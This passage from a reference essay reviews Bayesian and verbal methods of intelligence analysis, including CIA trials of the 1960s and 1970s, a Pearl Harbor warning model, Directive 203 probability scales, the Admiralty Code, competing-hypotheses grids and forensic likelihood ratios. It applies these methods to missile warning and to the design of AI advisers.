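Each week after that, every analyst gave a new overall estimate and listed the events that had influenced him. A coordinator merged the lists. For each event on the merged list, each analyst estimated how likely it was to have happened, how likely it would be if an attack were coming, and how likely if not. A computation then used these figures to update each analyst's Bayesian estimate from the previous week.

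No attack had come by the end of the month. Five of the six analysts had Bayesian estimates that were always lower than their intuitive ones, so Fisk judged that an official would have done better to follow the Bayesian estimates.

This is very weak evidence that the Bayesian method was better. By the same standard, an analyst who ignored the evidence and wrote "0%" every week would have done better than everyone. The six analysts were also all forecasting the same event, so their results are not six independent tests.

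Bayes' rule can measure how little a single non-event reveals about which forecasting method is better. Suppose one method gives a 10% chance of war and another gives 20%. Peace favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.125 (90% to 80%), whereas war would have favoured the higher forecast by a ratio of 2 (20% to 10%). It would take about six peaceful outcomes to offset the evidence from one war.

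Supporters of the method predicted that Bayesian estimates would rise above intuitive ones before a real attack. The events of September 1969 could not test this prediction, and waiting for a better test would take a long time. Zlotnick pointed out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the status quo usually continues, while the purpose of warning is to catch the rare occasions when it doesn't. Researchers can't choose to study only future surprises, because no agency can know in advance where it will be surprised. They can replay old crises instead, but they then have to set aside what they know about how those crises ended.

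The test did make disagreements much easier to understand. Before the test, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check these claims. Afterwards, Fisk could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign of peace. The records also showed when analysts disagreed about whether an event had happened. One participant wrote that the meetings exposed people to lines of analysis they were "dimly if at all aware" of.

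Fisk called this an accounting system, and it seems to be the trial's most convincing benefit. A manager could see from the records which later events had moved each analyst's Bayesian estimate, and by how much. The records could not explain why one analyst had started at 85%, because he gave that figure before anyone listed the evidence. An agency could keep such records without using Bayes' rule to produce the final number.

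### Two years of Middle East reports

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes longer trials by the CIA's Office of Political Research. They covered a possible North Vietnamese offensive in 1974, hostilities between the Soviet Union and China, and, from autumn 1974 to June 1976, war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

The Middle East analysts assigned probabilities to four possibilities, including a Syrian attack and an Israeli attack within 30 days. They usually started with a 70% to 95% chance of no major hostilities. For each report, they estimated how likely it would be under each possibility. For instance, when an Israeli minister described the economy as one of "war and scarcity", an analyst might think the remark 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it was not. The remark would raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack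 from 10% to 12%.

Each remark has a small effect, but an analyst who treated 20 of them as independent would raise the probability of war from 10% to about 89%. They are not independent, because ministers who make one such remark tend to make more, whether or not a war is coming. Schweitzer told analysts to rate only one of any set of overlapping items, which helps if they notice the overlap.

The trials had the same weakness as Fisk's, because none of the hostilities they covered broke out. According to Schweitzer, the Bayesian figures moved towards "no war" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, but he accepted that the method's predictive value was hard to know until a war occurred.

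The prior kept its full weight in every report. As the 30-day window moved forward, old evidence became irrelevant, so the office dropped it and recalculated from the analysts' original intuitive probabilities, which it also updated from time to time.

In the early trials, the reports showed each analyst's name beside his trend line, and a few analysts also chose ratings that would produce the result they wanted. The office almost eliminated this problem by removing the names from the Bayesian charts and giving the analysts a separate, named chart for their personal hunches. Like Edwards's experiment, this suggests that people are tempted to adjust their assessments of the evidence when they care about the total, though Schweitzer thought deliberate manipulation was rare.

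Readers liked the reports, which contained the evidence itself, a chart of the probabilities and the range of disagreement among analysts. This made them similar to the layered report described in this reference. Schweitzer suspected that readers valued the short, clear presentation more than the accuracy of the estimates.

### When the evidence depends on the hypothesis

The CIA trials also revealed problems with the likelihood ratios themselves. Zlotnick thought the hardest problem was that analysts judge whether a report is true partly by how believable they find its contents. An analyst who thinks Moscow would never put missiles in Cuba will doubt a refugee who says he has seen one there.

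An implausible report is less likely to be true, but an analyst should not lower the likelihood ratio for that reason. Suppose that refugees would report missiles 50% of the time if there were missiles and 5% of the time if there were none. The ratio is 10, which raises a prior of 5% to about 34%. If the analyst lowers the ratio to 2 because he thinks missiles are so unlikely that the report is probably false, he uses his low prior twice and gets only about 10%.

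Schweitzer's procedure made this mistake easy. He asked analysts to adjust their ratings for unreliable sources so that they would not have to score each source separately. Readers of the final figures could not tell whether an analyst distrusted a source because of its record or because of what it had reported.

The other problems Zlotnick described also arise when analysts try to combine evidence with beliefs about intent. A government can change its mind, so evidence about its policy becomes less useful over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said their aid to Cuba was defensive. Even if they had been honest, their statement would have been weaker evidence of their plans a month later.

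Some evidence influences the adversary instead of revealing what he is doing. President Kennedy warned Moscow several times in 1962 not to put missiles in Cuba, hoping to make missiles there less likely. An analyst applying the method mechanically might raise the odds of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way. Zlotnick suggested asking what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it. This gives the computer a usable ratio, but it makes the analyst judge the hypothesis directly, which the method was supposed to avoid.

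Vague hypotheses are also a problem. "No invasion" could mean a quiet border or heavy pressure that stops short of war. Suppose troops move to the border in 90% of invasions, 80% of pressure campaigns and 5% of quiet periods. If the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that "no invasion" would mean a quiet border, troop movements have a likelihood ratio of about 7. After weeks of threats, he may think "no invasion" would almost certainly mean a pressure campaign, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The troop movements then barely change his estimate, although they will look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows that an invasion followed. His small reaction may still be right if he raised the odds of invasion when the threats began.

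### Pearl Harbor, half a day at a time

Blum and Paté-Cornell's study of Pearl Harbor is probably the fullest modern example of a model that combines intent with signals. They examine what a US Navy analyst could have concluded in the ten days before Japan's attack on 7 December 1941, when the Navy did not know where Japan's aircraft carriers were.

The model first estimates intent, which covers which of six places the carriers might strike and whether they have orders to go there at once or after a delay. Using documents from the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell started with a 6.2% chance that the target was Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, and a 55.3% chance that it was Manila Bay in the Philippines. After they accounted for the breakdown of talks between Japan and the United States and a report that Japan was forming two task forces, the chances rose to 9.5% for Oahu and 85.5%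 for Manila Bay.

Even this step would have improved on the analysis of the time. By this logic, the carriers were about 95% likely to attack American forces, but Navy analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as Japan's most likely targets.

Next, the model predicts the carriers' movements. It divides the Pacific into triangles 648 nautical miles on a side and estimates the chance that the fleet moves from one triangle to another in each 12-hour period. A fleet tends to move towards its target, so beliefs about intent affect beliefs about location.

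The sensor evidence is radio silence. The Navy last attributed a signal to the carriers on 26 November, and its intelligence office took the silence to mean that they were still in home waters. In the model, silence has the same 80% probability whether the fleet is at home or in the open ocean, so it is not evidence for one over the other. The probability falls to 50% if the fleet is near a likely target. A fleet bound for Manila would soon have been near the Philippines, while one bound for Oahu would have spent days in open water, so continued silence made Manila less likely and Oahu more likely.

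This is a clever use of missing signals, but it probably overstates how strong they are as evidence. The model allows for the possibility that one or both listening stations had failed. Apart from that, it assumes that silent half-days are independent of one another, given the fleet's location. But an admiral who wants to hide his fleet will probably order silence for the whole voyage, so many silent half-days could result from one decision.

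In the last step, the decision to warn, the model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. But even on 6 December, its probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%. It recommends the alert because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that failing to warn of an attack there would be 100,000 times as bad as issuing an alert. Under the simple threshold rule in the first section, that assumption would justify an alert at a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

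They found no record of how commanders in 1941 weighed these consequences, and they acknowledge that the model's recommendation to alert depends strongly on the figures they chose. Because the model gives so little weight to the drawbacks of an alert, it might have recommended many others in quiet months. They tested it on only one crisis, which ended in an attack, so the test cannot show how often the model gives false alarms. This is the opposite of the weakness in Fisk's case.

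The model is much more useful for locating a disagreement. A commander who rejects the alert can see whether he disputes the costs, the meaning of the silence or the low chance that Japan would choose Oahu. Blum and Paté-Cornell expect some leaders to distrust the final recommendation as the output of a black box, but to find the separate parts easier to understand. They also stress that the model can't detect a wrong prior. If an analyst thinks Manila far more likely than Oahu, the model will carry that belief through every later step.

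In earlier work on terrorism, Paté-Cornell (2002), in *Fusion of Intelligence Information*, combined a prior with each signal's rates of false positives and false negatives. She warned that people sometimes misunderstand these errors. A "false-alarm rate", for example, could mean the share of quiet days with an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. The first section's sensor gives an alarm on 0.01% of quiet days, but about 91% of its alarms on an ordinary day are false. Only the 0.01% belongs in the likelihood ratio, and a designer who used the 91% instead would treat a very good sensor as nearly worthless.

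### Why so few organisations used them

Nearly 50 years after Edwards's experiments, Blum and Paté-Cornell were still proposing the kind of system he had imagined. Nobody seems to have traced the delay to a single cause, but people who tried the methods described several obstacles.

The Bayesian methods were slow to use. Schweitzer's reports were at least three days old by the time readers received them, and he considered the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. The Pearl Harbor model needed about 14,000 probability estimates, though simple rules supplied most of them. Modern software could produce that many estimates almost instantly, but someone would still have to judge whether they were credible.

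Many analysts also disliked giving numbers. Critics told Zlotnick that the typical analyst was a "verbal and not a mathematical man". Supporters replied that people have always quantified their doubts when they place bets, and that analysts disagree just as much when they use words. Schweitzer found it fairly easy to get analysts to use numbers, although a few needed constant retraining. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that Samuel Wilson, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

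Some managers encouraged new methods. *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, an account of the CIA's experience, says that the agency's director, William Colby, ordered experiments with unconventional political analysis, and that two offices set up small staffs for this in 1973. A lack of official interest therefore can't be the whole explanation.

A better explanation may be that the aids solved only the easier half of the problem. In a study for the US Navy, *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) listed the main difficulties as choosing the hypotheses, finding the numbers and handling pieces of evidence that depend on one another. A computer that multiplies ratios correctly helps with none of these. Zlotnick conceded that intelligence officers worried about misjudging individual reports as well as about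 adding them up wrongly. They felt that more evidence with well-measured error rates would help them more than any formal logic.

Missile warning did combine sensor evidence with intelligence about the enemy, but by a much cruder method than Bayesian aids used. NORAD's two-out-of-three rule needed no probabilities, and officers could apply it in seconds. Barrett and colleagues also cite an account of Russian procedures in which the satellite signal becomes less important in a crisis, and radar data alone can be enough to send a missile-attack warning. Such rules are quick to apply and easy to teach, but they fix the weight given to political tension in advance, regardless of what the tension is based on.

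Bayesian methods did better when analysts could check their numbers. Schweitzer described identifying military units in photographs as a perfect application. A group of ten tanks might appear in 90% of photographs of one kind of unit and 10% of photographs of another, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The analysts started with educated guesses about these percentages, then supplemented them by studying units whose identity they already knew.

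## What do the rules of intelligence analysis keep apart?

Bayesian methods never became routine in intelligence work, but US analysts now have to make some of the same separations in words. Their main rulebook is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI has since amended the directive, for example to require annual training, and still includes it in *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list of these rules.

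### Information, assumptions and judgements

Analysts must make clear which of their statements report underlying intelligence and which express an assumption or a judgement. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions.

Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the mistaken Cuba estimate of 1962, illustrates the difference between observation and judgement in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with an officer's briefing on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. He adds that it is almost certainly military, and then that its owners might make it part of their network of strategic bases. The photographs show the runway. Calling the airfield military takes some knowledge of the country, and the last statement is a guess about its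 plans.

A missile warning can mix the same kinds of statement. An infrared sensor detects only heat, so even "missile launch" is a judgement. That judgement is usually reliable, but a report that lists it as raw information hides the step at which the Soviet satellites went wrong in 1983. The report on the Chinese ship had the same fault, because it presented a chatbot's inference as fact.

Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their minds. A break-even prior does part of this by putting a number on how wrong an assumption about the enemy would have to be to change the conclusion. But the 1962 Cuba estimate showed that stating assumptions openly is weak protection on its own.

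Even checking whether analysts have followed the directive is hard. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people use the directive's criteria to rate the reasoning in 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters agreed poorly despite training, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. A well-rated report can also be wrong. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025), Riehle compares three tests that agencies have used and finds none of them perfect. The tests are compliance with such standards, accuracy, and effect on a decision-maker.

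### Words for probabilities

In 1951 Kent's office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what this meant, and was startled when Kent put the chance of an attack at 65%. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed fixing the meaning of a few phrases, so that "almost certain" would mean about 93% and "probable" about 75%. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent's effort did not succeed at the time, but Directive 203 now contains a scale much like his.

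| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but it is poorly suited to nuclear warning because it stops at 1%. A prior of 1 in 100,000 and a crisis prior of 1 in 1,000 are both below that, although the difference between them can raise the chance of attack from 9% to 91%. A 6% chance of nuclear war and a 19% chance are both "very unlikely". "Almost certain" covers both a 95% chance, which means being wrong 1 time in 20, and a 99% chance, which means being wrong 1 time in 100, so the term is too broad for a government that would launch only at 99%.

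Rounding also discards useful information in forecasts on ordinary political questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common verbal scales, including the one for US analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and extreme probabilities did not explain the loss of accuracy.

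### How likely, and how sure?

ODNI separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst who uses a phrase such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers might confuse the two. By that standard, the "confidence-scored alerts" in DIU's solicitation are ambiguous, because the score could express either one.

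It is less obvious how a leader should use a statement of confidence. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, examines this question using the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, officials gave President Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single figure can replace such a range, and is clearer and logically equivalent. They think confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might move that figure.

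The invented example for 1983 supports them on the second point. Waiting for the radars would change the 17% crisis figure to 0.2% if they detected nothing, or to about 95% if they also reported missiles and had a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the radars were broken and no more evidence was coming, the probability would still be 17%, but waiting would achieve nothing.

Their first point is right as arithmetic, and it is a good argument for a fused report. But someone has to choose the weights used to condense a range. When the range comes from two views of the adversary, weighting them equally is itself a judgement about the adversary. A president may reasonably want to make that judgement himself, or at least to know who made it.

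In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three components that a bare "moderate confidence" does not distinguish: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. In their experiments, each component affected national security professionals' views of risky decisions differently, and inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart.

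Likelihood and confidence are also less independent than the directive's wording suggests. Irwin and Mandel found in 2023 that analysts and other people treat the two as related, which is sensible near the ends of the likelihood scale. Someone with a poor basis for judgement should rarely reach 99%, because the ways that basis might be wrong should already have lowered the figure. A judgement of "99% likely, low confidence" therefore usually means that somebody has left an uncertainty out of the calculation.

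### Grading the source and the story

Someone often has to grade a report before analysts judge what it means. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted, uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. An improbable report from a trusted agent might be graded A5.

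The letter rates the source's record, which is roughly what is needed for a likelihood ratio. The number is the problem, because under NATO's 2003 standard information gets a 5 if it contradicts earlier reporting or conflicts markedly with the target's established pattern of behaviour. This builds in the mistake Zlotnick described, of doubting a report because its contents are hard to believe. A satellite alarm based on the same sensor reading might get a 5 on a quiet day and a 2 in a crisis, so an officer who then allows for the political situation counts that situation twice.

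Such grading can also stop beliefs from ever changing. Suppose three refugees independently report missiles in Cuba, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. Together, the reports should raise a 5% prior to 98%. But if an officer grades each report a 5 because it contradicts the established pattern, and sets it aside, he will judge the third report against the same 5% prior as the first.

Raising a report's grade because another report confirms it can cause the opposite error. Suppose two reports each have a ratio of 3, which gives a combined ratio of 9. If each is upgraded because of the other, a reader may give each a ratio of 9 and multiply them to get 81.

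Irwin and Mandel criticised these methods in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), arguing that the grades mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They proposed a list of questions for evaluators to ask themselves. Studies of how evaluators use the code support the criticism. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that evaluators mostly chose matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3, although they were supposed to use the two scales independently. Later research suggested that they used the source's reliability to help judge the information's credibility.

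Readers also have trouble with these grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains pairs of graded reports and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. He also asked them to put a probability on each grade. In a third of cases, a captain's probabilities did not support his choice. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 as more trustworthy, so the ranking depended on which word the question used.

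Even the best grade, A1, can mean very different things. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a survey in which 82 intelligence experts translated A1 as 93% on average, C3 as 61% and F3 as 53%. If 93% is the probability that the information is true, an A1 report of a nuclear attack means a 93% chance of attack. The paper's own model instead treats such a figure as the chance that the informant reports the truth, whichever hypothesis is correct. The likelihood ratio is then 93 divided by 7, or about 13, which would raise a prior probability of attack of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 7,500.

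### A matrix of hypotheses

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a grid and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Heuer thought that evidence could disprove a hypothesis but never confirm it, so the analyst counts only the inconsistent evidence and chooses the hypothesis with the least of it.

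The next table applies a simple version to the 1983 alarm, scoring −1 for "inconsistent" and −2 for "very inconsistent". The usual software also weights each item by its credibility and relevance.

| Evidence | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report launches | Consistent, 0 | Inconsistent, −1 |
| Only five missiles | Inconsistent, −1 | Consistent, 0 |
| Radars show nothing, but cannot see yet | Neutral, 0 | Neutral, 0 |
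| Relations with Washington are very poor | Consistent, 0 | Consistent, 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The grid helps lay out the problem by showing that the silent radars do not yet count either way and by giving the size of the attack its own row. But its totals are equal, which under ACH's rules suggests that attack and no attack are about equally probable. The earlier calculation put the probability of attack at 0.2% on a quiet day and 17% in a crisis.

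The method goes wrong partly because it leaves out the prior probability of an attack. An analyst could add a row for the rarity of nuclear attacks and score it −2 against "attack". This would rank the hypotheses correctly, but −2 is the lowest score available, so something that happens one day in 20 could get the same score as something that happens one day in 100,000. Poor relations score zero under both hypotheses because most crises end peacefully, even though a level of tension that precedes nearly every attack and occurs on only 1% of other days has a likelihood ratio of almost 100.

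Controlled tests of ACH have mostly been discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that made one explanation "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with Admiralty grades. Some participants used an ACH grid, and the others gave their judgement without one.

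ACH had no measurable benefit. Some of the cases were mirror images, with the evidence for the two explanations swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. The ACH users were off by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They also revised their probabilities too little in response to the evidence, as Edwards's participants had. Applying Bayes' rule to their own readings of the grades gave answers an average of 33 points away from 50%, but their adjusted estimates were only 13 points away.

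ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had rated as worthless. An informant who is right half the time provides no information, but such informants had about 30% as much effect on users' judgements as a perfect one, so three of them could roughly cancel out one excellent source.

Two earlier experiments that Karvetski and Mandel recount matter more for missile warning because they found the two errors that most distort it. In one, intelligence analysts who used ACH were less likely to take account of a relevant base rate than analysts who didn't use it. In the other, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

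Supporters of ACH can fairly reply that the method is supposed to make analysts think of explanations they would have missed, and the graffiti cases supplied both explanations in advance. The participants were also not intelligence analysts. But the analysts in the earlier tests did no better with ACH. Simple training in probability looks more promising. In another experiment by Mandel, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable, but 83% did after brief training with tree diagrams.

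### The case for a single judgement

Separating everything has a drawback, because a leader with a few minutes to decide needs a conclusion, and the people best able to draw one are often those who know the evidence. The Cipher Brief published a complaint that Directive 203 lists relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among nine standards, on the sixth page of eight. The complaint recalls Kent's view that analysis is useless if it arrives too late or has no clear link to a decision.

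An item's position in a list is weak evidence of its priority, and the directive does require a clear main message at the beginning. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A stronger objection is that evidence often has little meaning without context. The extra coded messages between London and Washington in October 1983 meant something different to an officer who knew about Grenada than to one who did not. If an adviser gave the President only a list of readings, the President would have to interpret them with less knowledge and less time than the analysts have.

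Giving leaders the parts separately also carries a political risk, because they can change whichever assumption prevents the answer they want. That is harder to do with a single figure from a respected office.

These arguments are strong against a report that presents only the evidence, but much weaker against the kind that Directive 203 calls for, in which analysts combine everything, state their conclusion first and then identify what it is based on. That kind of report is close to a layered report, though it uses words rather than numbers. Also, a leader who is determined to ignore a single figure can do so without separating it into its parts.

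### Applying the rules to a machine

ODNI does not yet seem to have published a version of Directive 203 for AI. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026) describes policy standards from the same modernisation effort, but these concern AI in cyber defence. The existing directive covers all the agencies' analytic products, so an analyst who drafts a report with a chatbot should already have to meet it.

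Several of its rules would suit an AI adviser unchanged. The adviser could state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, give the main alternative explanation, and list the assumptions that matter most. The rule that analysts explain any change from earlier judgements would be especially useful during an attack warning, when the probability might change every few seconds. A program can record that the probability rose from 9% to 91% because a second sensor alarmed, while a hurried officer might not have time to write down the reason.

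A language model can label something it has inferred as "information", so its own labels are not enough to separate information from judgement. Engineers could reserve that label for readings that the software copies directly from a sensor's records, and mark everything the model writes as judgement.

Numbers would have to replace the probability scale, with enough range to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. For sensors, measured detection and false-alarm rates should replace the Admiralty letter, and the credibility number should be dropped because it depends on what the evaluator already believes. An ACH grid could still be used as a display if likelihood ratios replaced its scores and the prior had its own row.

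Confidence is harder to transfer to a language model because ODNI lets an analyst's understanding of the topic count towards it, and there is no agreed way to measure that understanding in a model. A model will readily answer "high" or "moderate" when asked for its confidence, but the word is of little use unless testing has shown what it corresponds to. It would be safer for the adviser to report which evidence is still missing, when it should arrive, and how much each possible result would change the probability.

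## Who should supply the probability of hostile intent?

Courts face a similar question. A forensic scientist can compare glass on a suspect's coat with glass from a window broken in a burglary, but the jury has to decide whether the suspect committed the burglary, using evidence the scientist never saw. Many forensic scientists therefore think an expert should report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. An AI adviser built on this principle would report the strength of the sensor evidence, and someone else would supply the probability that the adversary intends to attack.

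### The expert and the court

In the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), experts assess how much more probable their observations would be under one account of events than under another. The judge or jury decides which account is true, because that depends on all the evidence.

Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which comparing a bullet with a gun yields a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but the gun is one of 100,000 that were equally likely to have fired the bullet before the comparison. The odds that this gun fired it are then only 1 to 10, almost exactly the odds of an attack after the first section's alarm on a quiet day.

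The main argument for the rule is that it keeps experts within their expertise. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* points out that the prior depends on everything except the expert's own evidence. An expert who estimates it is therefore no longer speaking as an expert. In a related point, the Regulator distinguishes between levels of question. A doctor can give evidence that someone struck a blow, but not that the blow was a criminal assault. Similarly, a sensor engineer may know whether a missile was launched without knowing whether a government has started a war.

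The rule also prevents double counting. If a fingerprint examiner weakened her conclusion because the suspect had an alibi, and the jury then considered the alibi too, the alibi would count twice.

People may misread the likelihood ratio. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale, based on European guidance, that describes any ratio from 1,000 to 10,000 as "strong support". The alarm in the first section has a ratio of 9,900, so it would count as "strong support" for an attack that has a 9% chance of being real. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested how lay people understand likelihood ratios, and concluded that this research does not show which way of presenting them works best.

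### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that a likelihood ratio is a personal judgement. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies her prior odds by her own likelihood ratio, and nothing in the rule justifies substituting someone else's.

Their argument is partly mathematical. "Attack" and "no attack" each cover several scenarios, and the probability of the evidence differs between them. The likelihood ratio is therefore a ratio of two weighted averages:

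likelihood ratio = Σ (weight × probability of the evidence) over attack scenarios ÷ the same sum over no-attack scenarios

Each weight is the probability of its scenario given an attack, or given no attack. These weights are also priors, so an expert who leaves the main prior to the court has usually still had to choose some smaller ones.

The earlier example with five missiles used a 1 in 100 chance that an attack would open with about that many, which gave a likelihood ratio of 198. A strategist who thinks the enemy would probably begin by trying to kill the leadership might put that chance at 1 in 5. The ratio is then 3,960, and the posterior probability of attack on a quiet day rises from 0.2% to 3.8%, even though the assumptions about the sensor and the rarity of attacks are the same.

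Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, called this a straw man. They agreed that jurors should not simply adopt an expert's likelihood ratio, but said no one had ever suggested they should. In practice, the expert explains how she reached the ratio, the other side cross-examines her, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it.

Gittelson and colleagues were wrong that no one had suggested it. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, quote a 1992 proposal by Robertson and Vignaux that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson was one of Gittelson's co-authors. More recently, *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends that judges and juries use the expert's ratio directly. But Gittelson and colleagues are right that cross-examination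 gives jurors some chance to discover that an expert's assumptions differ from their own.

Lund and Iyer want the recipient to treat the expert's likelihood ratio as new evidence, and to ask how often this expert would report such a figure if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Suppose an officer hears that the sensor's likelihood ratio is 9,900, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its false-alarm rate is 1 quiet day in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. His probability of an alarm on a quiet day is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00109. This doubt lowers his likelihood ratio to about 900, and the chance of attack after an alarm from 9% to 0.9%.

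To help recipients judge this, Lund and Iyer want experts to publish test results, such as 100 blind tests without a mistake. Such results would be useful for an AI adviser too, but 100 perfect tests show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least about 33.

Their objection is a good reason to list the assumptions behind a likelihood ratio, but not to prefer a fused report, which contains the same personal judgements plus a prior.

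### When advisers compare notes

The case for likelihood ratios is stronger when several advisers need to pool what they know. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Salamon and Rayhawk describe Jane and James, who each think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time. Jane flips it five times, gets five heads, and now thinks it 65% likely to be biased. James gets four heads and a tail, and thinks it 39% likely.

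Together they have seen nine heads and one tail, which makes the coin 83% likely to be biased, whereas averaging their answers would give 52%. They can get the 83% by exchanging likelihood ratios, which are about 7.5 for Jane and 2.5 for James. These multiply to about 19, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into roughly 5 to 1.

In missile warning, the mistake could be much larger. Suppose two allies each have a sensor like the one in the first section, the sensors fail independently, and both raise an alarm. Each ally applies a prior of 1 in 100,000 and tells the other that the probability of an attack is 9%. They seem to agree that an attack is unlikely, but their combined evidence makes it 99.9% likely. Either could have worked this out if they had exchanged their likelihood ratios of 9,900, or at least stated the prior they used.

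Salamon and Rayhawk note that their advice holds only for independent evidence. It also assumes that everyone has a reasonable prior and can do the arithmetic. Someone with neither may be better off with a finished estimate, so sharing likelihood ratios suits warning centres and computers better than it suits a president.

### How a president differs from a juror

A president's advisers need to do the equivalent of cross-examination before any alarm, by studying the warning system's test results and assumptions, because the president may have five minutes, no opposing expert, and no judge to exclude an untested figure. In court, a juror may hear evidence for days while lawyers test it. English courts admit expert opinion only if it is relevant, reliable enough, outside the court's own knowledge and from a competent witness. An expert who faces an unexpected question can ask for time to consult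 the resources at work.

A president also differs from a juror in that he is supposed to use his beliefs about the adversary. Sullivan (2019) argues that asking jurors to rely on their personal beliefs about the facts does harm, and that they should decide on the evidence itself. A president's intelligence agencies exist partly to inform his beliefs, and he may even know things that they do not, such as what a foreign leader has just told him by telephone, or that his own government has begun a secret operation that the adversary could mistake for the start of a war.

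These differences weaken the comparison with courts. A jury supplies the prior because it hears all the evidence, but a president may know less about the adversary than his intelligence staff do. The forensic argument is a good reason for sensor engineers not to supply the prior, but a much weaker reason for the president to invent one during an alarm.

### Can intent have a probability?

If probability is a degree of belief, as Edwards thought, anyone with an opinion about the adversary can express it as a probability. A decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. A president who would launch at 99% certainty, but decides not to after a single alarm, is acting as if the prior were below about 1 in 100.

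Some methods can also help people estimate the probability. An official could consider whether an attack today seems more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 10,000 balls. She could then check whether her answer fits her other beliefs. For example, a crisis prior of 1 in 1,000 per day adds up to a 1.3% chance of attack over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis. If that seems far too low for such a crisis, she should raise the daily figure.

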